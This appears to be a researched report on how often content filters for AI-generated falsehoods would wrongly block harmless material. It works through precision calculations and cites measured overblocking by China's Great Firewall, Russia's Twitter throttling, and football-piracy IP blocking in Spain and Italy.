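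Even a moderate correlation between the two tests' errors can greatly increase how often both wrongly flag the same item. Suppose the origin test wrongly flags 1% of accurate human-made items and the falsity test wrongly flags 5%. If the errors are independent, both tests wrongly flag 0.05% of such items. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, both wrongly flag about 0.48%, nearly ten times as many. In the worst case, the falsity test wrongly flags every item that the origin test does, and the combined rate is 1%.

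A plausible combined false positive rate for accurate work by people therefore ranges from a few thousandths of a percent, for long text if the errors are independent, to several percent, for images or video from a breaking event. For accurate AI-made material, a plausible rate is roughly 1% to 10% at thresholds that catch a worthwhile share of the falsehoods.

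## What do small error rates become at national scale?

A filter that wrongly flags only one in a hundred harmless items can still block mostly harmless items if they greatly outnumber falsehoods, as they probably do in ordinary internet traffic.

### Precision

Precision, the share of blocked items that really were targets, depends on the detection rate, the false positive rate and the prevalence, which is the share of all items that are targets:

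precision = (detection rate × prevalence) ÷ (detection rate × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Precision is the share of all traffic that the filter blocks correctly, divided by the total share it blocks. That total also includes the share blocked by mistake, which is the share of traffic that isn't a target multiplied by the chance that the filter wrongly flags it.

Suppose five million people in a country each open 200 items a day, or 1 billion in total, and 0.1% of those items are AI-generated falsehoods. Suppose also that a filter catches 95% of the falsehoods and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. Each day it would block 950,000 of the million falsehoods and 9.99 million of the 999 million other items. About 9% of the 10.94 million blocked items would be falsehoods.

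The table repeats the sum with other values, keeping the detection rate at 95%.

| Prevalence | False positive rate | Correct blocks a day | Wrong blocks a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 950,000 | 9,990,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9,500,000 | 9,900,000 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 950,000 | 999,000 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 0.011% | 950,000 | about 106,000 | 90% |

If falsehoods were ten times as common, precision would rise about as much as if the filter's false alarms were ten times as rare. Catching more of the falsehoods hardly helps, since even perfect detection would raise the 9% precision in the first row by less than half a percentage point.

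The last row is calculated backwards from 90% precision, which allows at most one wrong block for every nine correct ones. With 950,000 correct blocks, the limit is about 106,000 wrong ones. Among 999 million harmless items, that is a false positive rate of about 0.011%, or one in 9,500.

A developer who wanted to be 95% sure that a filter wrongly flags fewer than one in 9,500 harmless items would have to run it on about 28,400 such items without a single error. Those items would also have to resemble the country's real traffic. The largest set of human-written passages described above had 1,992.

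A supporter of filtering could argue that readers of harmless material may care less about precision than about how much of that material disappears. That share is 1% however rare falsehoods are, which is still a lot for one person. Somebody who opens 200 items a day would hit two wrong blocks daily and a correct one about every five days. If the filter wrongly blocked only one in 9,500 harmless items, the same reader would hit about eight wrong blocks a year, which many people might accept in return for about 69 correct ones.

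Errors would also be less evenly spread than these averages imply. If the software wrongly flags a popular news report, it blocks the report for everyone who tries to open it, so a single error can cause a million wrong blocks in an afternoon.

### Accurate material made with AI

The false positive rate in the formula is an average over all harmless items, so it doesn't show how much more often the filter wrongly blocks accurate AI-made items than human-made ones.

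Suppose the billion items are texts of several hundred words and a fifth of the accurate ones come from AI. On the most cautious figures from the combined estimates above, the filter wrongly blocks 0.002% of accurate human texts and 2% of accurate AI-made texts, and it catches 49% of the falsehoods. Each day it would block about 490,000 falsehoods, 16,000 accurate human texts and 4 million accurate AI-made texts. About 11% of the blocked texts would be falsehoods.

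A government that saw no value in accurate AI-made text could leave those 4 million items out of its count of errors and report a precision of 97%. It would then be filtering AI writing in general, including machine translations, weather summaries and the work of people who draft in a second language with a chatbot's help. The 97% figure also depends on the two tests making independent mistakes. If the falsity test erred on every human text that the origin test wrongly flagged, the number of human texts wrongly blocked would rise from 16,000 to 800,000, and precision would fall to about 38%.

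When accurate AI-made texts are counted, the falsity test can reach 90% precision only if it wrongly flags no more than about one in 3,700 accurate items. The estimates above assumed that it would wrongly flag between one in 50 and one in ten.

### How common are AI-generated falsehoods?

Nobody appears to have measured the prevalence of AI-generated falsehoods in a country's traffic. The available figures measure other things.

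The European Digital Media Observatory collects monthly counts from fact-checkers in the EU and Norway. In its *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026), 35 organisations reported 1,525 fact-checking articles for September 2026. Of these, 235 (15%) dealt with false stories created or manipulated using AI, such as videos of floods in Nepal and Tibet. The share is higher in Britain, where the charity Full Fact says it is nearly a quarter of everything it checks (*What's the harm?*, 2026).

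These percentages are shares of the stories that fact-checkers chose to examine, most of which were false. They indicate how often a known falsehood involves AI, not prevalence, which is how often any item, including a recipe or a football score, is an AI-generated falsehood. EDMO told the EESC, an advisory body of the EU, that it compiles them from a monthly questionnaire about the disinformation its members detected, so the figures omit falsehoods that no fact-checker noticed. A fake that ten million people saw can also count the same as one that a few thousand saw.

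The share also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. In October 2025, 210 of the fact-checkers' 1,722 articles, or 12%, were about AI-made falsehoods, according to EDMO's *AI-Generated Disinformation Hits a New Record in October as Information Integrity Crumbles* (2025). In December the number rose to 252 out of 1,605, a record 16% (EDMO, 2026). In June 2026 it was 210 again, but the share was 15% because the fact-checkers had published only 1,361 articles (EDMO, 2026). EDMO thought AI-made fan videos for the men's football World Cup had probably pushed up June's figure.

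Counts of AI-run news sites have a different weakness, which is that they quickly go out of date. NewsGuard (2026) had identified 3,006 "AI content farms" by March 2026 and was finding 300 to 500 more each month. At that pace the total would be between about 5,600 and 7,400 by early December. Pangram's detector flags sites with a substantial portion of AI-made content, and NewsGuard's analysts remove false positives. To qualify, a site must also fail to disclose its use of AI and look as though people write it. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, adds that the site must publish without significant human oversight.

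None of these criteria requires a site to publish false claims. NewsGuard describes the sites as frequent sources of false claims, but a content farm that rewrites accurate agency reports would qualify too. The group closest to a filter's target is the much smaller set of 358 sites that NewsGuard links to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that spreads false stories through imitation local newspapers.

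The number of AI news sites found also depends heavily on who is counting. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports more than 15,000 French AI news sites alone, five times NewsGuard's total for 16 languages.

Even an exact count of sites wouldn't establish prevalence, because it doesn't measure how often people read them. NewsGuard estimates that the sites typically publish dozens of articles a day. If 3,006 sites each published 50 a day, all of them false, and readers in the illustrative country opened each article once in total, falsehoods from these sites would make up 0.015% of the billion items. If they opened each article ten times, the share would be 0.15%.

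Studies of what people read and watch come closer. *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020) estimated that fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet. News of every kind made up at most 14.2%, so fake news was at least 1% of the news people consumed. But the data predate the current generation of AI systems, include television, and measure time rather than items. Because the study identified fake news by its publisher, it also counted accurate articles on unreliable sites as fake and missed false ones on reputable sites.

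Multiplying the two kinds of figure gives a very rough estimate. If 15% of falsehoods involve AI and falsehoods are 0.15% of everything people consume, AI-generated falsehoods are about 0.02% of it. For news alone, where falsehoods are 1%, the share is 0.15%. A filter with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% would have a precision of about 2% across all content and 12% for news. The true prevalence may be higher now, since AI has made falsehoods cheaper to produce, but it would have to be around 9% of all items for the same filter to reach 90% precision.

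Prevalence can reach that level in a narrow stream, such as videos tagged with the name of a city in the hours after an attack there. If 20% of those clips were AI-generated falsehoods, the same filter would reach 96% precision. However, its false positive rate would be hard to keep at 1% on such footage, and a provider couldn't see the tags that identify these videos.

### Blocking a site because of its pages

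The calculations so far assume that the filter can remove one item at a time. When it has to block a whole domain, it also wrongly blocks the site's true pages.

Suppose a government puts 100 sites of 500 pages each on a blocklist. Ninety of them publish AI-generated falsehoods on 40% of their pages, and the other ten are harmless sites listed by mistake. The list's precision is 90% by site but 36% by page, because 18,000 of the 50,000 blocked pages are falsehoods. When the sites are the same size, precision by page is precision by site multiplied by the share of false pages on the correctly listed sites, here 90% × 40%.

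Mistakes do more harm when they block large sites. If one of the ten harmless sites is a newspaper with 50,000 pages, the list blocks 99,500 pages and precision by page falls to 18%, even though the government has still wrongly blocked only ten sites.

The rule for blocking a site also matters. A strict government might block any domain on which the software flags a single page. With a false positive rate of 1%, a site with 500 harmless pages would then have a 99% chance of being blocked. Even at the much lower rate of one in 9,500, a site with 10,000 harmless pages would have a 65% chance. The rule would block most large archives, newspapers and forums.

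Listing a site only when many of its pages are flagged works much better. At a false positive rate of 1%, a harmless 500-page site would produce about five false alarms, and chance alone would almost never produce 50. If errors were independent, a government that listed only sites with at least 50 flagged pages would therefore make few mistakes about which sites publish falsehoods. But a satirical magazine, or a fact-checker that reproduces fakes to debunk them, could reach 50 because the software makes the same mistake on page after page.

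Waiting for 50 flagged pages also lets a new site publish its first falsehoods unhindered, and it doesn't reduce the loss of true pages on a site that belongs on the list.

### How China limited a rule that hit ordinary traffic

Censors who block by other criteria face the same problem with small error rates. Wendzel and colleagues describe a model in which a censor classifies traffic, estimates the collateral damage of acting on the result, and then decides what to do. They also cite an earlier survey that found censors try not to risk false blocking.

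In November 2021, China's national filter began blocking connections that looked fully encrypted from the first byte, a disguise that some censorship-evasion tools use. In *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023) worked out the rule and simulated it on live traffic at a university. It would have blocked about 0.6% of normal connections, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes censorship-evasion software. At that rate, a filter handling a billion normal connections a day would wrongly block about 6 million.

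The censor applied the rule to only about 26% of connections, and only to certain address ranges belonging to popular data centres, where people can cheaply rent a server. It left alone the big CDNs, including Cloudflare and Akamai, and most home and business addresses. In a scan of a tenth of the internet's older-style (IPv4) addresses, 98% were unaffected.

If ordinary connections were spread evenly over all addresses, these limits would reduce the share wrongly blocked from 0.6% to about 0.003%, or one in 32,000. This is only a rough estimate, because real traffic is far from even and the mix at one university may differ from the mix crossing China's border. It also leaves out follow-up connections to the same server, which the filter cut for 180 seconds after each block. Wu noted in a later presentation that the blocking stopped on 15 March 2023.

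The limits probably weaken the filter only slightly, because people who evade it through a rented server connect to that server repeatedly. With a 26% chance of a block each time, the chance of at least one block in ten connections is about 95%. An ordinary connection that matched the rule by accident would get through about three times in four.

A filter for AI-generated falsehoods couldn't easily copy either limit. Sampling a quarter of connections would let about three-quarters of readers see a fake video, and most need to see it only once. Restricting the filter to suspicious data centres would help against propaganda sites on rented servers, but many falsehoods circulate on large platforms and on sites behind CDNs, whose addresses the Chinese rule spared.

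## How many harmless sites does blocking by name catch?

The estimates so far are for a filter nobody has built, but researchers have counted the harmless sites caught by real filters that block by domain name. The largest counts come from China's national filter, usually called the Great Firewall.

In these counts, a site is "harmless" if the censor didn't mean to block it. When China blocks a human rights organisation on purpose, the block doesn't count as an error. The counts therefore measure mistakes in the filter's rules, which any government that blocked by name could make, whatever it was trying to block.

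### How the Great Firewall picks out a name

The firewall's DNS equipment injects forged replies to lookups for forbidden names, but it cannot remove the real reply. The user's computer accepts whichever arrives first, and the forged one usually travels a shorter distance. For *How Great is the Great Firewall?* (2021), Hoang, Niaki and colleagues looked up censored names from a machine in China, and the forged reply arrived first more than 99.9% of the time.

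The equipment compares each name with a list of forbidden patterns. In the pattern "*.torproject.org", the asterisk stands for any characters, so the pattern covers every name under the site of the Tor Project, which makes an anonymity browser. In 2020 China was using "*torproject.org", without the first dot, which also covers unrelated sites such as mentorproject.org and ventilatorproject.org.

### What GFWatch counted

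The firewall inspects lookups that enter China as well as those that leave, so researchers can test it from abroad. Hoang and colleagues built GFWatch, a system that sends lookups from an American university network to two of their own computers in China. Neither computer runs DNS software, so any reply must be a forgery. GFWatch tested each name at least three times a day, because packets get lost and the firewall sometimes fails under heavy load. Whenever a name drew a forged reply, the researchers tested it again from inside China.

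Tests from April to December 2020 covered an average of 411 million domains a day and 534 million different domains in all. About 311,000 of these domains triggered forged replies.

To work out the patterns, the researchers added random characters before and after each censored name, with and without a dot, and recorded which variants the firewall still blocked. This reduced the 311,000 names to 138,700 "base domains", the shortest strings that trigger a block. About 113,800 of these blocked a name and everything beneath it, as a careful rule would, and 11,800 blocked one exact name. The other 13,000 were looser. Most of them blocked any name that ended in the listed string, even with no dot before it, and about 700 blocked any name that contained it.

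The loose patterns caught 41,000 harmless domains, and three patterns accounted for more than a third of them. The pattern 919.com caught 11,227, jetos.com caught 2,346 and 33a.com caught 1,837. The Portuguese words for "projects" and "objects" end in "jetos", so jetos.com blocked ccmprojetos.com and itemsobjetos.com. Another pattern, sscenter.net, blocked dentalwellnesscenter.net and chesscenter.net.

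Hoang and colleagues also checked whether the firewall was using a fast but approximate matching method, which would block some names at random. The firewall blocked none of the 200 million invented names they tested, so the errors came from how the patterns were written.

### Why the error rate is both 0.01% and 13%

The 41,000 harmless names were about 0.008% of the 534 million different domains tested, or 0.01% of the 411 million tested on an average day. They were also 13% of the 311,000 domains that the firewall blocked.

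Both figures are correct. The first is the false positive rate, and the second is the share of blocks that were mistakes, so precision was 87%. They differ so much because targets are rare, as in the earlier calculations. The censor meant to block only about 270,000 of the 534 million domains, or one in 2,000. In a random batch of 13,000 domains, the firewall would block six or seven targets and one other domain by mistake.

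Somebody registering a new website faced only a tiny risk of being blocked by accident. But about one in eight blocked names should not have been on the blocklist, which would matter to a court reviewing it.

Matching names is still far more accurate than judging content. A detector with a false positive rate of 1%, applied once to each of the same 534 million domains, would wrongly flag about 5.3 million of them, 130 times the number of harmless domains that China's patterns caught. But a name filter enforces a list that somebody else made, so its errors add to the list-maker's. If a government chose its sites with 90% precision and blocked them with patterns as loose as China's were in 2020, precision would fall to about 78%.

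### What the 13% leaves out

The figure may be too high because only 25,600 of the 41,000 harmless names had any DNS record, and some of those probably led to empty pages. About 87% of the base domains had a record. If the same was true of all the names the firewall blocked on purpose, harmless names made up about 10% of the blocked names that had a record.

In other respects the figure is too low. Hoang and colleagues treat every name beneath a listed domain as an intended block, so a pattern covering all of tumblr.com or blogspot.com produces no errors in their count, however many harmless blogs it blocks. China also blocked scratch.mit.edu, a site where children learn programming, because the authorities considered some of its content anti-China. This affected about three million Chinese users. Citizen Lab's *GFWatch* (2021) reports that the shopping platform storenvy.com was blocked over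 one shop that sold Uyghur cultural products. A filter for AI-generated falsehoods would target particular false items, so blocks like these would count as overblocking.

The blocking also affects readers in other countries. About 5,100 of the harmless names have all their DNS servers in China, so a lookup from abroad must cross the firewall and may return a forged reply. Public resolvers then store the false answer and pass it on. Hoang and colleagues found false records for 77,000 censored domains in the caches of popular resolvers, including Google's and Cloudflare's.

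The firewall was also slow to block some new sites. ccpcoronavirus.com appeared on the researchers' test lists in April 2020, but the firewall didn't block it until July, and covidhaber.net stayed open from April until September. Hoang and colleagues take the uneven delays as a sign that people as well as software maintain the blocklist. A fake video does most of its damage within days, so blocking it months later would do little good.

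### China's three lists and their corrections

GFWatch measured only DNS filtering. To cover the other filters, *GFWeb* (Hoang, Dalek and colleagues, 2024) tested more than a billion names between February 2022 and September 2023 and found that the firewall keeps a separate list for each of three filters.

| Filter | Where it reads the name | Base domains blocked in an average month |
|---|---|---|
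| HTTP | The unencrypted page request | 528,000 |
| DNS | The lookup | 247,000 |
| HTTPS | The SNI field | 24,000 |

The HTTPS list is by far the shortest, although most browsing now uses HTTPS. The researchers suggest this is because the HTTPS filter takes more resources to run and the HTTP filter has had longer to accumulate names. Among blocks that lasted at least three months, they found about 21,800 base domains that were on the HTTP and DNS lists but not the HTTPS list. A reader who has the true IP address of one of these sites and connects over HTTPS gets past all three filters, although the firewall may still block the address. Only about 7,100 names were on all three lists.

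The researchers also found that China had corrected nine of the ten worst patterns from 2020 by adding the missing dot. A few loose patterns remained, such as "*archive.today" in the HTTP filter. The researchers call the problem largely mitigated but give no new count of harmless names, so it is unclear how far the 13% has fallen.

The correction suggests that the loose patterns were mistakes. A censor would have had little reason to tighten the rule if it had wanted to block every name ending in 919.com, for example to catch a family of sites that kept changing the digits in front.

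The same study found that the firewall began deliberately blocking chat.openai.com, huggingface.co and many domains with "GPT" in their names after China published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023. These blocks cut off whole AI services, whether their output was true or false.

### A province with far broader rules

In August 2023, internet users in Henan province began reporting that they couldn't open sites that worked elsewhere in China. Wu, Zohaib and colleagues (*A Wall Behind A Wall*, 2025) rented servers there and found a second firewall, which inspects traffic leaving the province and reads site names from HTTP requests and the SNI field. They found no equivalent in six other provinces and cities.

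Researchers tested 227 million domains a week between December 2023 and March 2025, with a gap of about seven months. China's national firewall blocked 741,542 of them at some point, while Henan province's firewall blocked 4,196,532, or nearly 2% of everything tested. The researchers also tested a million popular sites daily from November 2023. Henan's firewall blocked 175,925 of these at least once, compared with 25,441 for the national one.

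Much of the difference came from rules that covered whole categories of address. On some days in early 2024, Henan blocked all 5,334 .com.au sites on the popular list, which are mostly Australian businesses. For several weeks it also blocked all 2,075 South African sites under .co.za and all 1,547 British ones under .org.uk. Then it lifted the rules. Half of the domains Henan ever blocked stayed blocked for 21 days or less, while more than half of those blocked by the national firewall stayed blocked throughout the 256 days of measurement.

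Wu and colleagues say these Henan rules may be overblocking, but they couldn't establish why the province kept adding and removing them. Nobody can calculate the precision of Henan's blocking without knowing what the operators intended. If blocking all of .com.au was a mistake, that single rule wrongly blocked more popular sites than many censors' entire lists contain.

Henan's firewall also missed most of the traffic it was meant to block. It detected a forbidden name only in packets whose TCP header, the control information at the front, was exactly 20 bytes long. On an American university network, only 19% of TLS packets had such headers, so Wu and colleagues estimate that the firewall could stop only about a fifth of the connections it targeted. A filter can therefore severely overblock and underblock at the same time.

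The national firewall's patterns were better but imperfect. About 95% of those that Wu and colleagues inferred from its SNI filter matched either one exact name or a name and its subdomains. Most of the rest mistakenly left out the marker for the end of the name. Written this way, a rule for example.com would also block example.community.

### Newer addresses

Each of these systems also has to handle IPv6, the newer, longer form of IP address that some readers now use instead of IPv4. Martiny, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the IP Gap*, sent lookups for 714 sensitive domains to thousands of resolvers worldwide over both. Nearly all the censoring countries they studied blocked some lookups over IPv6, but most did so less thoroughly than over IPv4, and Thailand blocked 80% fewer on average. *ProtoScan* (2025) confirms that China censors over IPv6, and an earlier study it cites found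 largely the same HTTP keyword lists on both. So IPv6 has mainly added to underblocking, though the gap will probably shrink as censors update their equipment.

### Four characters in Russia

On 10 March 2021 Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, began slowing Twitter because the company had not removed posts the regulator considered illegal. In *Throttling Twitter*, Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2021) found that the equipment read the site name in the SNI field and, if it was a Twitter name, discarded packets above a limit of 130 to 150 kilobits per second. At that speed, their 383-kilobyte test picture takes 20 to 24 seconds to load.

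One of the names was t.co, the address Twitter uses for shortened links. The first version of the rule looked for those four characters anywhere in a name. The Record's *Academics* (2021) quotes the network analyst Doug Madory, who noticed that "t.co" also appears in microsoft.com and reddit.com. It appears in any .com name with a "t" just before the dot, including rt.com, the site of Russia's own state broadcaster.

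Several Russian government websites went down on the same day. Techdirt (2022) lists them, including the regulator's own, among the sites that the string caught. But the regulator's address, rkn.gov.ru, doesn't contain "t.co", so the string cannot have matched it directly. Officials blamed a fault at the state-owned provider Rostelecom, according to Global Voices (2021), while commentators suspected the new equipment. The evidence supports the string match as the cause of the Microsoft, Reddit and RT outages, but the cause of the government outages is unclear.

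The operators seem to have corrected the rule quickly. When Xue and colleagues tested the 100,000 most popular domains, only t.co and twitter.com triggered the slowdown. Twitter removed 91% of the posts in question, and in May the regulator stopped slowing the site on fixed lines but not on mobile networks. OONI's *New blocks emerge in Russia amid war in Ukraine* (2022) reports, based on tests that volunteers ran, that providers slowed Twitter again after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and then blocked it by 4 March.

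### Telling a block from a fault

A website may fail to load because its server is down or a link is overloaded, so researchers need evidence that only deliberate interference would leave. The silent computers in China provide that evidence for DNS. Wu and colleagues applied the same idea to encrypted connections. Their servers accepted connections but never sent data or closed them, so any packet that closed a connection had to come from equipment between the user and the server. Henan's packets were easy to recognise because each carried the same ten unnecessary bytes. They arrived after about 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 18 for the national firewall's packets, so they came from equipment closer to the user.

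Martiny and colleagues had to rely on other people's resolvers, so they first discarded any that gave wrong answers for three domains the researchers owned. They then connected to each address that the remaining resolvers returned and checked whether the server there held a valid certificate for the site. They counted a lookup as censored only if this check failed three times.

Slow connections are the hardest to attribute to filtering, because congestion also slows traffic. Xue and colleagues recorded a visit to Twitter and replayed it between Russian connections and their own server. They then replayed a copy with every byte inverted, which kept its size but made the name unrecognisable. Only the original ran slowly, so its content must have been the trigger.

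A confirmed block may not come from the national censor. Hoang and colleagues found that two Chinese hosting companies, Aliyun and QCloud, redirect requests for sites that lack a government licence, and each did so for more than 36 million of the names tested. China Telecom redirected 478,000 names to an anti-fraud warning, and fewer than half of those names had an IP address. Users had earlier reported seeing the same warning on baidu.com, China's best-known search engine. Attributing all these blocks to the Great Firewall would greatly exaggerate its blocklist.

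Testing from outside China can miss blocked sites. Among 10,000 popular domains, Wu and colleagues found 479 that the national firewall blocked when they tested from inside the country, but usually only 411 when they tested from the United States. The outside tests missed google.com and docker.com, among others. Henan's firewall didn't respond to outside tests at all. Testing from inside is more complete but can put local people at risk, so the researchers used rented servers in data centres. Their Henan results cover one provider, and home connections may differ.

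*Day in the Life of RIPE Atlas* (2025) uses a worldwide network of small measuring devices, called probes, that look up 50 popular domains through their local resolvers. The study compares the answers with Google's and accepts any address in a network that Google's answers also point to. This avoids false alarms but may miss some blocks. Ukraine and Latvia both formally block the Russian social network vk.com, but only 18% of probes in Ukraine and 37% in Latvia received false answers for it.

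These methods don't measure how many people tried to open a blocked site. Only 1.3% of the base domains on China's DNS list in 2020 ranked among the 100,000 most popular sites, and many of the 41,000 harmless names may have had few Chinese readers. But Russia's four-character filter affected heavily used sites, including Microsoft's and Reddit's.

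## How many harmless sites does blocking by address catch?

Blocking by IP address catches every site that shares an address with the target, whereas a loose name rule catches sites with similar names. Almost all sites share an address with other sites. Van der Sar's *Growing IP Address Sharing Raises Collateral Damage Risks for Pirate Site Blocking* reports that researchers from Stanford University and Cloudflare found only 0.2% of .com, .net and .org domains had an address to themselves in February 2025.

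The best-measured cases are in Spain and Italy, where internet providers block addresses to stop pirated football broadcasts. Both systems try to block material within minutes of it appearing, as a filter for viral fakes would have to, though neither targets falsehoods.

### Spain on match days

In December 2024 a commercial court in Barcelona ordered Spanish internet providers to block addresses that carry pirated matches of LaLiga, the top division of Spanish men's football, while the matches are on. LaLiga and the television arm of the telecoms company Telefónica had requested the order. According to Coinerella's *First, You Got To Get Mad*, a blog post by a developer living in Spain, the ruling lists 123 addresses and lets the applicants add "successor" addresses at their own discretion. The blocks began in February 2025. A month later LaLiga's president, Javier Tebas, reportedly said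 that around 3,000 addresses were being blocked every weekend.

OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, published in June 2026, is the most thorough measurement of the harm. Volunteers' devices in Spain tried to connect to test websites between 1 January and 1 June 2026, and OONI compared the results with those from a control machine in Frankfurt. OONI counted an address as blocked on a provider's network in a given hour if at least two tests ran from that network in that hour and more than 90% of them failed, which means all of them if there were ten or fewer. The address also had to fail less than 1% of the time from Frankfurt, over more than five tests. This strict rule will miss some real blocks but should rarely report a false one.

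To find out which sites were on the blocked addresses, OONI looked up 9.2 million domains four times a day. The domains came from popularity rankings, lists of sites that censors often target, and public records of encryption certificates. About 6% of the domains (554,507) used an address that some provider blocked during a match, though OONI reports the share as 5.8%. On several networks, blocking only 4 to 20 addresses in an hour cut off more than 400,000 domains. In Telefónica's worst hour, the blocking affected 478,052 domains.

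Spain's blocks hit a share of domains several hundred times larger than China's loose name patterns, which caught about 0.01% of the domains tested in 2020. The comparison is rough because OONI's list favours popular sites and China's blocks were permanent. Over the five months, OONI recorded 144 hours in which Telefónica's blocking affected more than 400,000 domains, so a site on those addresses was unreachable at least about 4% of the time, mostly at weekends.

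The damage per address varied enormously with the way each company hosts its customers.

| Company | Blocked addresses | Affected domains | Domains per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare (main network) | 2,218 | 501,305 | 226 |
| Squarespace | 1 | 18,592 | 18,592 |
| Amazon (main network) | 4,286 | 11,647 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 12 | 972 | 81 |

Amazon mostly rents customers their own addresses, while Cloudflare and the website builder and host Squarespace put thousands of customers behind one address. Cloudflare's average number of domains per address is misleadingly low because a few of its addresses carry most of the domains.

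OONI counted 7,441 blocked addresses belonging to 36 organisations, but it found 7,334 of them through a different test on a single provider, Digi. Equipment on Digi's network was intercepting TLS connections to these addresses using a self-signed certificate with a placeholder company name. Coinerella reproduces a notice about the Barcelona ruling that Digi shows its customers, so Digi probably intercepts the connections to display it.

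Those 7,334 addresses hosted only 10,759 of the domains. The other 107 addresses, which OONI identified from failed connections, must therefore have hosted the remaining 98%.

The affected sites include those of Amnesty International in Ireland, UNICEF in Italy, the Arizona legislature and Australia's register for people who want to bar themselves from gambling. Few people in Spain were probably trying to open these during a match, but the blocks also hit health services, which mattered more. Coinerella reports that Madrid's public health authority was unreachable on the afternoon of 14 December 2025. A month earlier, the blocks had taken down hospital websites and a tool that emergency departments use to calculate children's medication doses.

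The 554,507 domains include the pirate sites that LaLiga meant to block, and OONI doesn't say how many of those there were. Even if there were 5,000, they would make up less than 1% of the domains.

OONI began its domain lookups only on 4 May 2026. For the four months before that, it assumed sites had the same addresses as in its earliest scan, so it may be wrong about when a particular site went down. Most of the other limits lead to undercounting. For example, volunteers test only the addresses of sites on OONI's lists, so OONI can't detect a block on any other address.

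Cloudflare, which is fighting LaLiga in court and benefits from a high count, paid for part of the research. OONI says it worked independently, and it has published its data. LaLiga disputes the method but accepts that blocking by address also catches legitimate sites. Its *Official statement* (2025) said that the blocked addresses carried illegal content "alongside legitimate material" and that the blocks had affected legal businesses.

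### Italy's 30-minute rule

Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, runs a platform called Piracy Shield under a law of July 2023. A rightsholder submits a ticket listing addresses or domains, with evidence of piracy, and Italian providers must block them within 30 minutes. The platform stores the evidence, but nobody at AGCOM or the providers checks it before the block takes effect. The rightsholder is responsible for its accuracy. When the system started in February 2024, it had no procedure for lifting a block.

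AGCOM doesn't publish the list and has refused every request for it, according to Prado in *Live-Event Blocking at Scale*. Prado helped reconstruct it for *90th Minute*, a 2025 study by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, led from the University of Twente. The researchers started from a list that someone had leaked on GitHub, described as random data. They checked it against two public web pages, one from AGCOM and one from an Italian provider called Infotech, where anyone can look up a single address or domain. AGCOM's page has a CAPTCHA, so they entered 7,624 addresses by hand. The leaked list proved genuine, containing about 99% of the address blocks that Infotech reported as active and 94% of the domain blocks.

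By 4 June 2025, rightsholders had used the platform to block 10,918 addresses and 42,654 domains. AGCOM had lifted only 152 of the address blocks, or 1.4%. It had lifted 56% of the domain blocks, but Sommese and colleagues think it did so mainly to make room, because the platform could originally hold only 18,000 domains.

The researchers searched about 262 million domains, and 1.8 billion more names from certificate records, for any that depended on a blocked address or domain but weren't on the blocklist themselves. They found 7,114, of which 1,931 responded to a web request. After inspecting those pages by hand, they judged 510 unrelated to streaming and 617 related to it, and couldn't classify the other 804. Blocks on 131 addresses had caused 508 of the 510 wrong blocks. Another 665 harmless sites had been blocked earlier but no longer were. The affected domains stayed blocked for about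 320 days on average.

The Italian list contained about 100 times as many addresses as the 107 behind most of Spain's damage, but Sommese and colleagues found far fewer harmless sites on it. Part of the gap comes from the counting rules, since the researchers counted only working sites that somebody had looked at, while OONI counted every domain on a blocked address. The rest probably comes from hosting, as many of the Italian blocks hit small hosting companies that pirates favour. One of these companies, GZ Remittance, accounted for 9.5% of the addresses. But in February 2024, less than a month after the launch, blocking a Cloudflare address listed in one ticket made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy.

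Blocking by domain also cut off harmless services. At 18:56 on 19 October 2024, a rightsholder submitted drive.usercontent.google.com for blocking. Google Drive and YouTube both depend on that domain, and both failed in Italy for several hours. AGCOM lifted the block that night, but DNS resolvers had stored the false answer and kept returning it into the next day. At one point the blocklist also included a Google address that Telecom Italia was using to show customers its notice about blocked sites.

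Because the Italian blocks have no end date, they also hit people who acquire an address after the pirates have left. About half the blocked addresses no longer responded when the researchers tested them. Owners had leased out 453 of the addresses after the block, and AGCOM had unblocked only two of these. A Portuguese hosting company rented one blocked address from the German provider Hetzner. It noticed the problem when it lost email contact with its Italian customers, and asked for a new address without learning why the old one had failed. Since October 2024, the owner of a blocked address or domain has been able to ask AGCOM to unblock it within five days. But owners must first discover the block, then prove that the address or domain is not being used illegally.

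The same amendment lets rightsholders block an address or domain used "predominantly" for piracy, but doesn't define the word. It also requires VPN and DNS services anywhere in the world to carry out the blocks. In March 2025 AGCOM extended the scheme to live films and television series. When Sommese and colleagues wrote, Google's public resolver was the only foreign service they knew was complying. Coinerella reports that Italian authorities later fined Cloudflare €14 million for refusing to join, and that Cloudflare appealed in March 2026.

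### What the defenders say

LaLiga blames Cloudflare for the damage, arguing that it knowingly hides pirates among its legitimate customers. In *The Committee on Economic Affairs, Trade and Digital Transformation* (2025), the league said that 38% of the piracy of its content ran through Cloudflare in May 2025 and that piracy costs clubs and the wider sports industry €600–700 million a year. It said it documents each illegal broadcast and notifies the companies involved before asking for a block, but that only 11% of notices led to a suspension. Companies that cooperate, such as Akamai, can switch off a stream during the match, which makes an address block unnecessary.

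This argument has some merit, because providers often have no narrower method. A streaming server that feeds a pirate app may have no domain to block, or encrypted SNI may hide its domain. A 2023 paper from the EU's intellectual property office, which OONI summarises, accepted that blocking by address may be the only practical option in such cases. But it recommended blocking only during the event and excluding addresses known to serve many sites. Most Spanish providers limit blocking to the event but don't exclude those addresses.

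LaLiga has been less convincing about the effects of its blocking. In 2025 it told TorrentFreak, a news site that covers piracy, that the blocking had no "collateral impact on legitimate services", although it had acknowledged harm to legal businesses in a statement that February.

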